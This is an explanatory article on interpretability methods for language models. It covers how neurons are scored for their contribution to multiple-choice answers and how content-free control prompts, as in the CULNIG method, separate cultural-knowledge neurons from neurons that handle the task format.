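# Separating knowledge neurons from task-format neurons with content-free control prompts

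## How neurons are scored for their part in an answer

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a language model computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer, and they call each of these numbers a neuron. Some look for knowledge neurons, whose activity helps the model produce a particular fact or a body of facts, such as a country's laws or customs. They usually ask the model many multiple-choice questions, score each neuron for its contribution to the correct answers, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Some of these neurons have little to do with the facts and instead help the model follow the instruction or pick an option letter, whatever the question asks. One way to filter them out is to use a content-free control prompt, which is the same prompt with the question deleted.

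In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) used such a control in CULNIG, their method for finding neurons behind cultural knowledge. One of their questions comes from BLEnD, a benchmark on everyday life in 16 cultures: "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?" The question is followed by an instruction to choose one letter, give no explanation, and write the answer in JSON, a text format for structured data, and then by the options: A. cookie, B. egg, C. fruit, D. jelly.

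To answer this question correctly, a model has to read the instruction, recognise that the question is about the UK, recall what small children there tend to eat, match that to one of the four options, and output the option's letter in JSON. Most people would count only the recall as knowledge of British life, but the answer also fails if any of the other steps fails.

### What counts as a neuron

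The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a token's vector the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each token separately.

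In most recent models the MLP is gated. It multiplies the incoming vector x by two matrices, which yields two longer vectors, the gate vector g and the "up" vector u. It passes each gate value through a fixed curve φ, multiplies the result by the matching up value, and uses the product as a weight on one column d of a third matrix. The output is the sum of all the weighted columns:

MLP(x) = Σₖ φ(gₖ) · uₖ · dₖ

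Yamamoto and colleagues count each gate value gₖ as a neuron because it controls whether column dₖ enters the sum. With the usual activation functions, φ(0) = 0, so setting the neuron to zero removes its column. The choice is partly a convention. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) scores the up values instead because they gave better neurons in practice.

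For every token, an attention module computes a query, a key and a value vector. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. CULNIG also treats every coordinate of these three vectors as a neuron. It takes its concept of a neuron from Yu and Ananiadou (2023), who showed in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that the output of attention, like that of the MLP, breaks down into a weighted sum of matrix columns. By this count, Gemma-3-12b-it, one of the six models in the CULNIG experiments, has 737,280 neurons in the MLPs and 393,216 in attention.

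Much of the case for expecting to find facts in neurons comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The paper studies the older MLP without a gate, where each neuron has one row of input weights, the key, and one row of output weights, the value. The more closely the input matches the pattern the key detects, the higher the neuron's activation. The value makes certain next words more likely, and the layer's output is the sum of all values, each weighted by its neuron's activation. For example, a key might detect phrases about a period of time that end in "a", with a value that makes "while" more likely.

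To see whether real keys behave this way, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as fragments that end in "substitutes" or fragments about television shows. The evidence on the values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word after its key's top fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. The memories work in combination, and a single neuron would rarely hold a whole fact.

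Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) built on this picture in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* and coined the term "knowledge neuron". They used it for an MLP neuron that expresses one relational fact, such as that the capital of Ireland is Dublin. They gave BERT, an early transformer, sentences with the last item blanked out and scored each MLP neuron at the blank for its contribution to the correct word. They then kept only the neurons shared across paraphrases of the same fact, which left about four per fact. Later authors use the term more loosely, for neurons that support a whole domain.

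### Two attribution scores

A very active neuron can push the model towards the wrong word, or towards no word in particular, so activation, the simplest score, can be misleading. Yu and Ananiadou compared ways of choosing ten MLP neurons per sentence in Llama-7B by setting the chosen neurons to zero. Zeroing the neurons with the largest activations raised the average probability of the correct word from 21.5% to 22.9%, while zeroing those whose output most increased the log probability of the correct word lowered it to 9.2%.

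An attribution score has to measure a neuron's effect on the answer. Suppose a is the neuron's activation on a prompt, and P(v) is the probability of the correct answer when we set that activation to v. The neuron's effect is then P(a) − P(0), the drop in probability when we set its activation to zero.

Dai and colleagues estimated it with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had devised to assign credit to a network's inputs. It moves the inputs from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the gradient, the rate at which the output changes, along the way. The scores of all inputs then sum to the total change in the output, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Applied to one neuron that rises from 0 to a, the score is

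a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the gradient of P. Because only one neuron moves, this integral equals P(a) − P(0) exactly. In practice Dai and colleagues replaced it with an average over 20 steps.

The difficulty is cost. One could also get P(a) − P(0) by running the model once more with the neuron at zero, but as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out, such direct tests need a separate run for every component, and Gemma-3-12b-it has over a million neurons. Integrated gradients need several passes per prompt. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, judged that too expensive for scoring every neuron in models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. They used the same shortcut as CULNIG, the product of activation and gradient:

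score = a × P′(a)

The product follows from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curve P with its tangent at the actual activation:

P(v) ≈ P(a) + P′(a) × (v − a)

Setting v = 0 gives P(0) ≈ P(a) − a × P′(a), and rearranging gives P(a) − P(0) ≈ a × P′(a). Integrated gradients with a single step gives the same approximation. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient for every neuron at once. Using this approximation, Yamamoto and colleagues scored all neurons on all their prompts in at most four hours per model on one or two H100 GPUs.

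Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0, the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.60, and the gradient is 0.05. The neuron's score is 2.0 × 0.05 = 0.10, so the estimated probability without it is 0.50. A neuron with activation −1.5 and gradient −0.04 scores 0.06, so a neuron with a negative activation can also raise the probability of the correct letter. Yamamoto and colleagues give this as one reason to avoid methods that count only how often a neuron is positive.

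The forecast is good only where the curve is close to a straight line. Suppose P(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), an S-shaped curve, and the activation is 4. The model then gives the answer a probability of 0.98, and zeroing the neuron would lower it by 0.48, to 0.50. But the curve is almost flat at 4, with a gradient of about 0.018, so the score is only about 0.07, a seventh of the true effect. In an extreme case from Sundararajan and colleagues, the curve is completely flat at the input, so the gradient method assigns no credit to the function's only input. Integrated gradients avoid this error because they also include the gradients from the steep part of the curve.

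The evidence so far on how much this matters in real models is fairly encouraging. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested a close variant of this scoring method on Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier work had used a more laborious method to locate the addition neurons in one layer. The 40 top-scoring neurons in that layer included between 61% and 93% of the known ones, depending on the type of sum. Using zero as the reference point also looks arbitrary, since a neuron may never be at zero in normal use. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares it with measuring from the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt. The two versions ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of the top 1,024.

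A neuron has a different activation at every token, so its scores need to be combined. CULNIG takes the highest score over all tokens in a prompt, then sums over prompts, giving more weight to those where the model gave the correct answer a high probability. When Yamamoto and colleagues took the mean over tokens instead of the maximum, zeroing the selected neurons barely reduced the model's performance, perhaps because most words in a prompt have nothing to do with culture.

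### Masking and the random-neuron baseline

A score predicts one neuron's effect on the answer from the slope at one point. Researchers test these predictions by masking all the chosen neurons, which means setting them to zero while the model runs. They then see which abilities suffer, preferably on questions that weren't used to choose the neurons. Dai and colleagues found that masking the neurons for a fact cut the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by activation alone.

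The test can also contradict the score. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai's method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Zeroing the 20 top-scoring neurons raised the probability of the correct word by an average of 8 percentage points, although the scores alone would have suggested that these neurons stored facts. The study was small, covering only 20 prompts and one layer.

Masking neurons as a group also reveals effects that no single neuron shows. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model continue with a vowel after the word "an". They switched off nearly everything else in the MLPs of the six layers concerned, then removed the six neurons in every combination. Removing any one made almost no difference because the others compensated, but removing all six made the prediction fail. So a neuron can matter to an ability even when P(a) − P(0)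 for that neuron alone is close to zero.

Switching off thousands of neurons may make any large model worse, whichever neurons they are, so researchers also mask an equal number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison. One random draw is not enough, because results can vary between draws. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) reports averages over ten random trials, and Yamamoto and colleagues also used ten. In their tests of Gemma-3-27b-it, results on one cultural benchmark had a standard deviation of 7 points across draws, though the spread was far smaller in most of their models. On a set of law exam questions used by Onami and colleagues, random masking lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 35% to 10% and raised Qwen3-8B's from 14% to 44%, although they describe random masking as nearly harmless.

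Beating the random baseline shows only that the damage wasn't due to the number of neurons removed, and doesn't show what those neurons were doing.

### What a high score leaves open

In Dai's experiments the model's answer was the fact itself, such as the word "Dublin". Chen and colleagues switched to multiple choice because many answers run to a sentence or more, and a single option letter can stand in for them. But the letter doesn't state the fact, so an answer of C to a question about snacks contains no information about snacks. Both scores measure a neuron's effect on the probability of the correct output, whatever the reason for that effect. Suppose that without one neuron the model can no longer identify what British children eat, and that without another it writes "fruit" instead of the required letter. If removing either neuron lowers the probability of the correct letter by 0.10,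 an accurate score is the same for both.

The model may have answered correctly without recalling anything. With four options, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time, and *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) warns that attribution based on such lucky answers is misleading.

Masking also cannot show on its own whether neurons supply knowledge or handle the task format, because accuracy falls in either case. The size of the drop can help distinguish the two. Onami and colleagues zeroed the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons in Qwen3-8B and tested it on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. Accuracy dropped from 79% to zero, compared with 73% after random masking. A model that had lost only its knowledge of physics could still get about half the questions right by guessing. At zero, the model has most likely stopped giving usable answers,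 which suggests that some of the masked neurons were needed to handle the task format.

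## Evidence that some neurons serve the task and not the question

A task-format neuron helps the model follow the instruction, read the options or give its answer in the required form, whatever the question is about. For the question about British preschool snacks, the steps include recognising that the question is multiple-choice, following the instruction, finding the letter beside "fruit" (known as symbol binding), and writing that letter in JSON. Different neurons may handle different steps. The steps would be the same for a question about Korean weddings.

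Researchers know most about symbol binding. For instructions, the evidence is mainly about where the model processes them. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025), Llama models read a list such as "fruit: mango, metal: iron" and then the instruction "fruit?". Swapping in "metal" at a late enough layer no longer changed the answer, because the model had already begun to carry out the original instruction. In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) recorded which MLP neurons were active most often while models read 1,200 instructions of six kinds, including coding, mathematics and summarising. Some neurons recurred across the kinds, and Zhang and colleagues believe these handle instructions in general. But they counted only how often a neuron's activation was positive, and they point out that different kinds of instruction share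 vocabulary, so a neuron that responds to a common word would also recur.

To find neurons involved in recognising the task, Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, gave Llama-2-7b-chat prompts with a task description, five worked examples, and markers separating the user's turns from the model's. Adding noise at the markers did more damage than adding it anywhere else, so they looked for the neurons with the largest gradients there. Suppressing the neurons found for a task cut accuracy on that task from 56.8% to 13.8% on average, while suppressing neurons chosen from the gradients at all tokens cut it to 36.1%. The markers have no content of their own, which suggests that these neurons serve the task more than the particular example, although the model may already have moved information about the example to the markers. Many of the neurons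 weren't specific to one task, since suppressing them also cut average accuracy on the other seven tasks to 26.8%.

### From the right option to its letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a test that requires no recall. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours labelled A to D. Every model they tested could write "yellow" when asked for the word, so a failure on the lettered version must come from the format. Olmo 7B's accuracy on this test rose from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while some checkpoints from this period still did poorly on harder benchmarks. The model learned to match answers to their letters before it learned much of what those benchmarks test.

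To find where binding happens, researchers ran the same question twice with the correct option in different positions, then copied an internal vector from one run into the other. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, copying the last token's vector at layer 24 was enough to switch the model's answer letter, and a single attention head produced the effect. Layer 24 was also decisive for the colour questions and for HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. In later layers, attention raised the correct letter's score above the others, while the MLPs raised all four scores about equally.

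A neuron that raises the weight of all four answer letters by the same factor doesn't indicate which option is right, but it can still get a high attribution score. Suppose that without the neuron, the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.40, the three wrong letters a combined 0.10, and words that might begin a sentence the remaining 0.50. If the neuron doubles the weight of every letter, then after rescaling the correct letter has a probability of 0.53 and the wrong ones a combined 0.13. The correct letter is still four times as likely as the wrong ones combined, but its probability has risen by 0.13, which is the neuron's effect, P(a) − P(0). Neurons inside the binding heads, which CULNIG also scores, should get high scores too.

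Some of these mechanisms depend on familiar answer labels. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes attention heads in Chinchilla that focus on the correct answer letter and make it more likely. This explanation held only partly when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first raised the scores of A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the new labels only at layer 29.

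In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, to predict the winning option in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They then reassigned the letters without retraining the probes. Right after the last option, the probes could still identify the winner's position but not its new letter, which became readable only close to the answer. So the models seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards, which would let different neurons do the two jobs. The causal evidence is weaker, because editing the signal right after the last option barely changed the output. The models may not use the choice in the form that the probes detect.

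### Accuracy below chance

If different neurons recall the fact and produce the answer, masking could stop a model from producing the answer while leaving its recall intact. This may be why Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PIQA fell to zero. Onami and colleagues tested seven models on seven tasks, five of them multiple choice, and masked the top 0.5% of neurons for each. Accuracy ended below 8% in 33 of the 35 pairings of a model with a multiple-choice task. On PIQA, it ended below 3% for six of the seven models. In Song and colleagues' experiments, accuracy at classifying tweets as positive or negative dropped from 68.8% to 3.3%.

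Here too the models had probably stopped giving usable answers, because a model that was still choosing between the options could avoid the right ones so consistently only if it could identify them.

The unmasked scores in Onami's experiments are a reason for some caution, though. In 19 of the 49 pairings of model and task, the intact model did worse than the same model with random neurons masked. GPT-OSS-20B got 11% on PIQA when intact, 39% after random masking, and 23% after Onami and colleagues masked its top-scoring PIQA neurons. Gemma-4-E4B-it scored 0.8% on PIQA when intact. These models were probably failing at the format before masking, so some of the differences may come from the prompts or the scoring.

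A near-zero score also doesn't show that only the format broke. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a model's language. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, three were enough. With two masked, the model still gave "Paris" as the capital of France with a probability of 0.46, and with all three masked the probability was 0.000005. They count neurons differently from Onami, with over a billion in a 72-billion-parameter model, so Onami's sets may not include the same ones. But a set of several thousand top-scoring neurons could easily contain a few that the model needs for any kind of text.

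A masked model's written answers help to tell these cases apart. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct explained what heat does to a rubber band. With its language neurons masked, it got the physics right but made grammatical errors. With its physical-reasoning neurons masked, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This was a single question, but an accuracy score would not have shown this difference. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models with masked culture neurons did worse on questions about the culture concerned but mostly kept to the multiple-choice format.

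### The same subject in two formats

Another way to look for task-format neurons, without masking, is to keep the subject and change the format. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They studied six models whose layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, whether or not it helped towards a correct answer, and selected between 1% and 12.5% of them.

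For the same subject, neurons selected on multiple-choice questions and those selected on free-form text overlapped by 35.08% on average. Neurons selected on two samples with the same subject and format overlapped by 67.31% for multiple choice and 60.93% for free-form text. The overlap was lower across formats than within a format in all 24 combinations of model and selection size.

These texts differ in content as well as format because they come from different datasets. The free-form mathematics problems come from collections such as GSM8K, while the multiple-choice set includes SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Some of the gap must therefore reflect content.

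Their other figures suggest that subject matters more than format. Multiple-choice questions on different subjects shared about 21% of their neurons, averaged over the six models and four selection sizes, compared with 35% for one subject in two formats. Free-form texts on different subjects shared about 15%. One would expect this higher overlap for multiple choice if some neurons serve the format, but most of the selected neurons seem to depend on the subject.

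### Filtering neurons by how often they recur

To isolate knowledge neurons, researchers often count how many prompts each neuron scores highly on. They then keep or discard the neurons that recur, depending on which prompts they compare.

To remove neurons that respond to the grammar or wording of one sentence, Dai and colleagues kept only those that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron on more than about 70% of a fact's paraphrases. They adjusted this percentage until an average of two to five neurons remained. After this filtering, two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 0.09 neurons, while two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 of their roughly four. A neuron shared by the capitals of Ireland and France can hardly be what distinguishes Dublin from Paris. It may instead make city names more likely, which is close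 to detecting the task.

This filter keeps neurons for anything that all the prompts share. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". They found one BERT neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those", so the filter finds neurons for grammatical number as readily as neurons for facts. Every paraphrase of a multiple-choice question comes with the same instruction and letters, so Dai's filter would keep the task-format neurons. Shuffling the options, as in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, can remove a neuron that always favours B, but not one that helps bind the correct option to its letter, whichever letter that is.

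Comparing prompts about different facts reveals more of these neurons. In Balogh's test of GPT-2 Small, eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stores a fact about Paris would not be expected to rank that high for a prompt about Jupiter.

Chen and colleagues therefore penalised recurrence. They called the high-scoring neurons for one question its cluster, and multiplied each neuron's attribution score by its inverse cluster attribution:

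ica(n) = log( |C| / (c(n) + 1) )

Here |C| is the number of clusters and c(n) is the number that contain neuron n. Search engines use nearly the same formula to give less weight to common words such as "the". With 100 clusters and natural logarithms, a neuron in one cluster gets a weight of 3.9, a neuron in 30 clusters gets 1.2, and a neuron in 99 gets zero.

The penalty is gradual, so a neuron that recurs often can still reach the top of the list if its attribution score is very high. Chen and colleagues also deleted "common neurons", defined as those in more than 30% of clusters. To see what these neurons do, they checked which words each one's output makes more likely. One promoted "B" and words that start with it, such as "Bill", another promoted "C", and others promoted punctuation or words like "in" and "and".

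They then doubled the remaining neurons' values or set them to zero in Llama-2-7B. To measure how selective the effect was, they divided the average change in the correct answer's probability on the relevant questions by the change on unrelated questions. A higher ratio means a more selective effect.

| Neurons changed | School subjects, doubled | School subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
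|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Selected, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Selected, common neurons deleted | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Deleting the common neurons made the effect much more selective, as we would expect if they handle letters and stop words. But the test is biased toward this result. The unrelated questions are also multiple choice, so removing any neuron that matters to many questions will tend to shrink the ratio's denominator, whatever the neuron does.

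Onami and colleagues made the comparison across seven whole tasks and called a neuron shared if it was in the top 0.5% for all of them. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.005⁷ for each neuron, so one would expect chance alone to produce no shared neurons.

| Model | Neurons in the top 0.5% | Shared by all seven tasks | Percentage shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |
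| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |

In the two Qwen models, masking the neurons found for one task ruined performance on nearly all the others. Llama and Olmo showed the same pattern for most tasks. Once Onami and colleagues excluded the shared neurons from each task's set, masking the rest lowered accuracy mainly on the task they came from. In Qwen3-8B, 316 shared neurons therefore accounted for much of the damage to other tasks. In Llama, the top neurons were concentrated in the attention queries and keys before this exclusion, but for four tasks the remaining ones lay more towards the middle MLP layers. This would make sense if many of the shared neurons help the model read the prompt and follow its structure.

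However, removing the shared neurons probably misses some task-format neurons. Two of the seven tasks, translation and school mathematics, have no option letters. A neuron that only binds letters should not score highly on those two, so it would not count as shared and would stay in the set. Other format neurons may serve only one kind of prompt. In Gemma-3-12b-it, masking the PIQA neurons cut accuracy on PIQA to 1.4% but tended to leave the other tasks alone, even before the shared neurons were removed, so the model could apparently still answer other multiple-choice questions.

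### Knowledge that recurs

Recurrence filters can also remove too much, because a neuron may recur when many questions draw on the same knowledge. One of the common neurons that Chen and colleagues deleted favours the names of months, which looks more like content than format. Their 30% threshold could easily remove neurons that hold broader knowledge. The school-subject dataset has 552 questions, including 100 on biology and 100 on chemistry. If the count runs over the whole dataset, a neuron that helps with every biology question appears in 18% of clusters and is kept, but one that helps with every biology and chemistry question appears in 36% and is removed. Onami's shared neurons may also reflect content rather than format, since law exams, medical questions and translation may all draw on some of the same general knowledge.

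The problem is worse for a study of culture. In BLEnD, a neuron that supports knowledge of food and family customs in many countries would recur across a large share of the questions, and so would a neuron that handles option letters. Counting how often a neuron recurs can't separate the two, but a prompt that keeps the option letters and leaves out the question might.

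## How the question-free control works, step by step

Before anyone used content-free prompts to sort neurons, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used them in *Calibrate Before Use* to correct a bias in GPT-3's answers. They showed the model a few film reviews labelled Positive or Negative, then a new review to label. With four examples, changing only their order could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%, partly because the model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end.

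To measure this bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", which contains no evidence for either label. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 still gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. They corrected for this by dividing each label's probability on a real review by its probability on "N/A". A review that GPT-3 rates 60% Positive and 40% Negative is then classified as Negative, because 60/61.8 is less than 40/38.2. Across their tasks, the correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They also tried subtracting the probabilities instead of dividing, which worked better when the model had to write its own answer.

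A filler such as "N/A" isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of QNLI, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards yes, perhaps because the two strings match. CULNIG avoids this particular problem by deleting the question without replacing it.

Another forerunner comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), a classifier that saw only the hypotheses, which should make the task impossible, did significantly better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*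 (2023) explains, the hypotheses in such a dataset must contain clues to the label. This doesn't show whether a model that reads both sentences relies on those clues, a point that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats for more recent work.

Failure on half the input also doesn't rule out clues to the label. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, where only the two words together reveal the label. A model given both halves can get every label right by using the code, even though a classifier given only one half can't use it.

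Zhao and colleagues used a prompt with its content removed to measure bias in a model's output, and the hypothesis-only classifiers measured clues in a dataset. CULNIG applies the same approach to a model's neurons by comparing each neuron's attribution score with and without the question.

### The questions and their controls

For *BLEND*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 question templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They replaced "your country" with the name of each of 16 countries and regions, and usually had five people from each place answer. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the answer that most of these people gave. The wrong options are answers to the same question from other countries, at most one per country. The same question can therefore appear many times with different wrong options.

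Yamamoto and colleagues split these questions by topic. They used questions about food, work-life and sport to find neurons, and kept those about education, family, and holidays and leisure for testing. To stop questions with many versions from dominating, they sampled at most five versions of each question, which gave 12,701 instances for finding neurons and 10,331 for testing.

The split helps rule out neurons that hold only a few facts about food or sport, because masking those should do little harm on the other topics. It doesn't rule out task-format neurons, which are just as useful on the test questions.

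For this reason, each instance in the first set has a control:

| Part of the prompt | Full prompt | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK? | (nothing) |
| Instruction | Choose one letter, don't explain, answer in JSON | The same |
| Options | A. cookie, B. egg, C. fruit, D. jelly | The same |
| Last line | "Answer:" | The same |

Given the control prompt, a model can still follow the instruction, recognise a multiple-choice task, choose an option and write its letter. The prompt leaves out the question but keeps the options, which still carry some content, so the model can only guess from them that the task is about snacks, let alone British children.

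### From token scores to a subtracted score

Yamamoto and colleagues adapted their attribution score from Yang, Kang and colleagues (2023), who in *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination* looked for neurons that strongly affect a model's biased outputs. For a prompt x with the correct answer y, the score of a neuron with activation aᵢ at token i is

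sᵢ(x, y) = aᵢ × ∂P(y | x) / ∂aᵢ

The highest of these is its score for the prompt:

s(x, y) = maxᵢ sᵢ(x, y)

Its score on a dataset D is the weighted sum over all prompts:

s(D) = Σⱼ P(yⱼ | xⱼ) × s(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The reason for the weight is that a confident correct answer should reveal more about where the knowledge comes from than a lucky one. CULNIG computes this sum once for the full prompts and once for the controls, and takes the difference:

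subtracted score = s(full prompts) − s(control prompts)

Suppose that in the snack question a neuron scores 0.01 at "snack", 0.08 at "UK" and 0.02 at the last token. Its score for the prompt is the highest of these, 0.08. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70, this prompt adds 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.056 to the neuron's total. In the control, suppose the neuron's highest score is 0.01 and the probability of C is 0.30, which adds 0.003 to the control total. This pair of prompts then raises the neuron's score after subtraction by 0.053. Each raw score is weighted by the probability of C, which differs between the two prompts, so equal raw scores would not cancel out completely.

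The formula needs a correct answer for every prompt, and a list of four foods without a question doesn't have one. Yamamoto and colleagues don't state which answer they score in the control. They describe the control as the full prompt without the question and mention no other change, so they most likely keep the original answer, which here is C.

This detail affects which neurons the control can identify. A neuron that makes all four letters more likely raises the probability of C with or without the question, so it should score well in both prompts. But a neuron that links the model's chosen option to its letter could get a low score in the control, even though it is doing the same job. Without the question, the model may choose the cookie, and the neuron would then make A more likely at the expense of C.

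### Four neurons before and after

The totals below are invented. The format neuron helps the model answer with a letter, the knowledge neuron helps it recall what people eat in different countries, the mixed neuron does some of both, and the irrelevant neuron does almost nothing for these questions.

| Neuron | Score on full prompts | Rank | Score on controls | Subtracted score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
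| Format | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 0.55 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0.02 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4 |

If we kept the two neurons with the highest scores on the full prompts, we would choose the format neuron and the mixed neuron and miss the one that mostly supplies knowledge. After subtraction, we would choose the knowledge neuron and the mixed one. The format neuron still contributes more to correct answers than any other, but nearly all of its contribution remains when the question is removed.

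Dividing each neuron's score on the full prompts by its score on the controls, as Zhao and colleagues did with probabilities, would work badly here. The irrelevant neuron's ratio would be 2 and the format neuron's only 1.06, so the irrelevant neuron would move ahead of the format neuron. With over a million neurons, many scoring near zero, ratios would put a lot of noise near the top of the list.

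The subtracted score measures how much more a neuron contributes when the question is present. Yamamoto and colleagues intend it to measure the neuron's contribution to cultural knowledge alone, but the question gives the model a sentence to read and a country to recognise as well as something to recall. A neuron that responds only to "UK" has nothing to respond to in the control, so subtraction barely changes its score.

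### Selecting the neurons and removing name detectors

To find what they call culture-general neurons, which support cultural knowledge across countries, Yamamoto and colleagues rank all neurons by subtracted score. They keep the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons. In Gemma-3-12b-it, that is about 7,370 MLP neurons and 790 attention neurons.

They chose these thresholds by masking more and more of this model's top neurons. Beyond 1% in the MLPs and 0.2% in attention, scores on cultural questions fell no faster than scores on general language tasks, so the extra neurons no longer seemed specific to culture. They then used the same thresholds for the other five models. The cultural questions in the masking experiment included the three test topics, so for Gemma-3-12b-it the test data affected how many neurons they kept, but not the neurons' ranking.

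The next step targets name detectors. Yamamoto and colleagues score every neuron on CountryRC, where the answer is a country named in the passage, and delete the top 1% from their list. This step involves no subtraction, so a neuron in that top 1% is removed however high its subtracted score.

Subtraction and deletion treat a neuron with more than one function differently. If we deleted every neuron with a control score of 0.20 or more in the example above, we would remove the format neuron, but also the mixed neuron and whatever knowledge it carries. To select two neurons, we would then have to include the irrelevant one. Subtraction keeps the mixed neuron and counts only the part of its score that depends on the question.

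Deleting every neuron that is active in the control would leave hardly any, because CULNIG's MLP neurons are gate values, which are almost never exactly zero. Any deletion rule therefore needs a cutoff, and a neuron just above it is deleted even though one just below it keeps its full score.

However, deletion is more thorough at removing neurons that have nothing to do with knowledge. If the format neuron scored higher when there was a question to answer, with 0.90 on the full prompts but only 0.45 on the controls, subtraction would leave it in second place with 0.45, while deletion would still remove it.

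Yamamoto and colleagues don't explain why they subtract in one step and delete in the other, but the data suggest a practical reason. In the subtraction step, each control belongs to one full prompt and shares its options, so the two totals cover the same number of similar prompts. The deletion step uses CountryRC, which has only 25 problems per country, on unrelated subjects. Its totals would be much smaller than those from 12,701 BLEnD instances, so subtracting them would barely change the ranking.

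The number of neurons that CountryRC removes also gives a rough idea of what the subtraction achieves. In Gemma-3-12b-it, the thresholds give about 8,160 candidates, and 8,087 remain after the CountryRC step, so it removes only about 70. When Yamamoto and colleagues left out the subtraction, 6,494 remained, so CountryRC removed about 1,660. Subtracting the control scores must therefore exclude nearly all of those 1,660 neurons before the CountryRC step.

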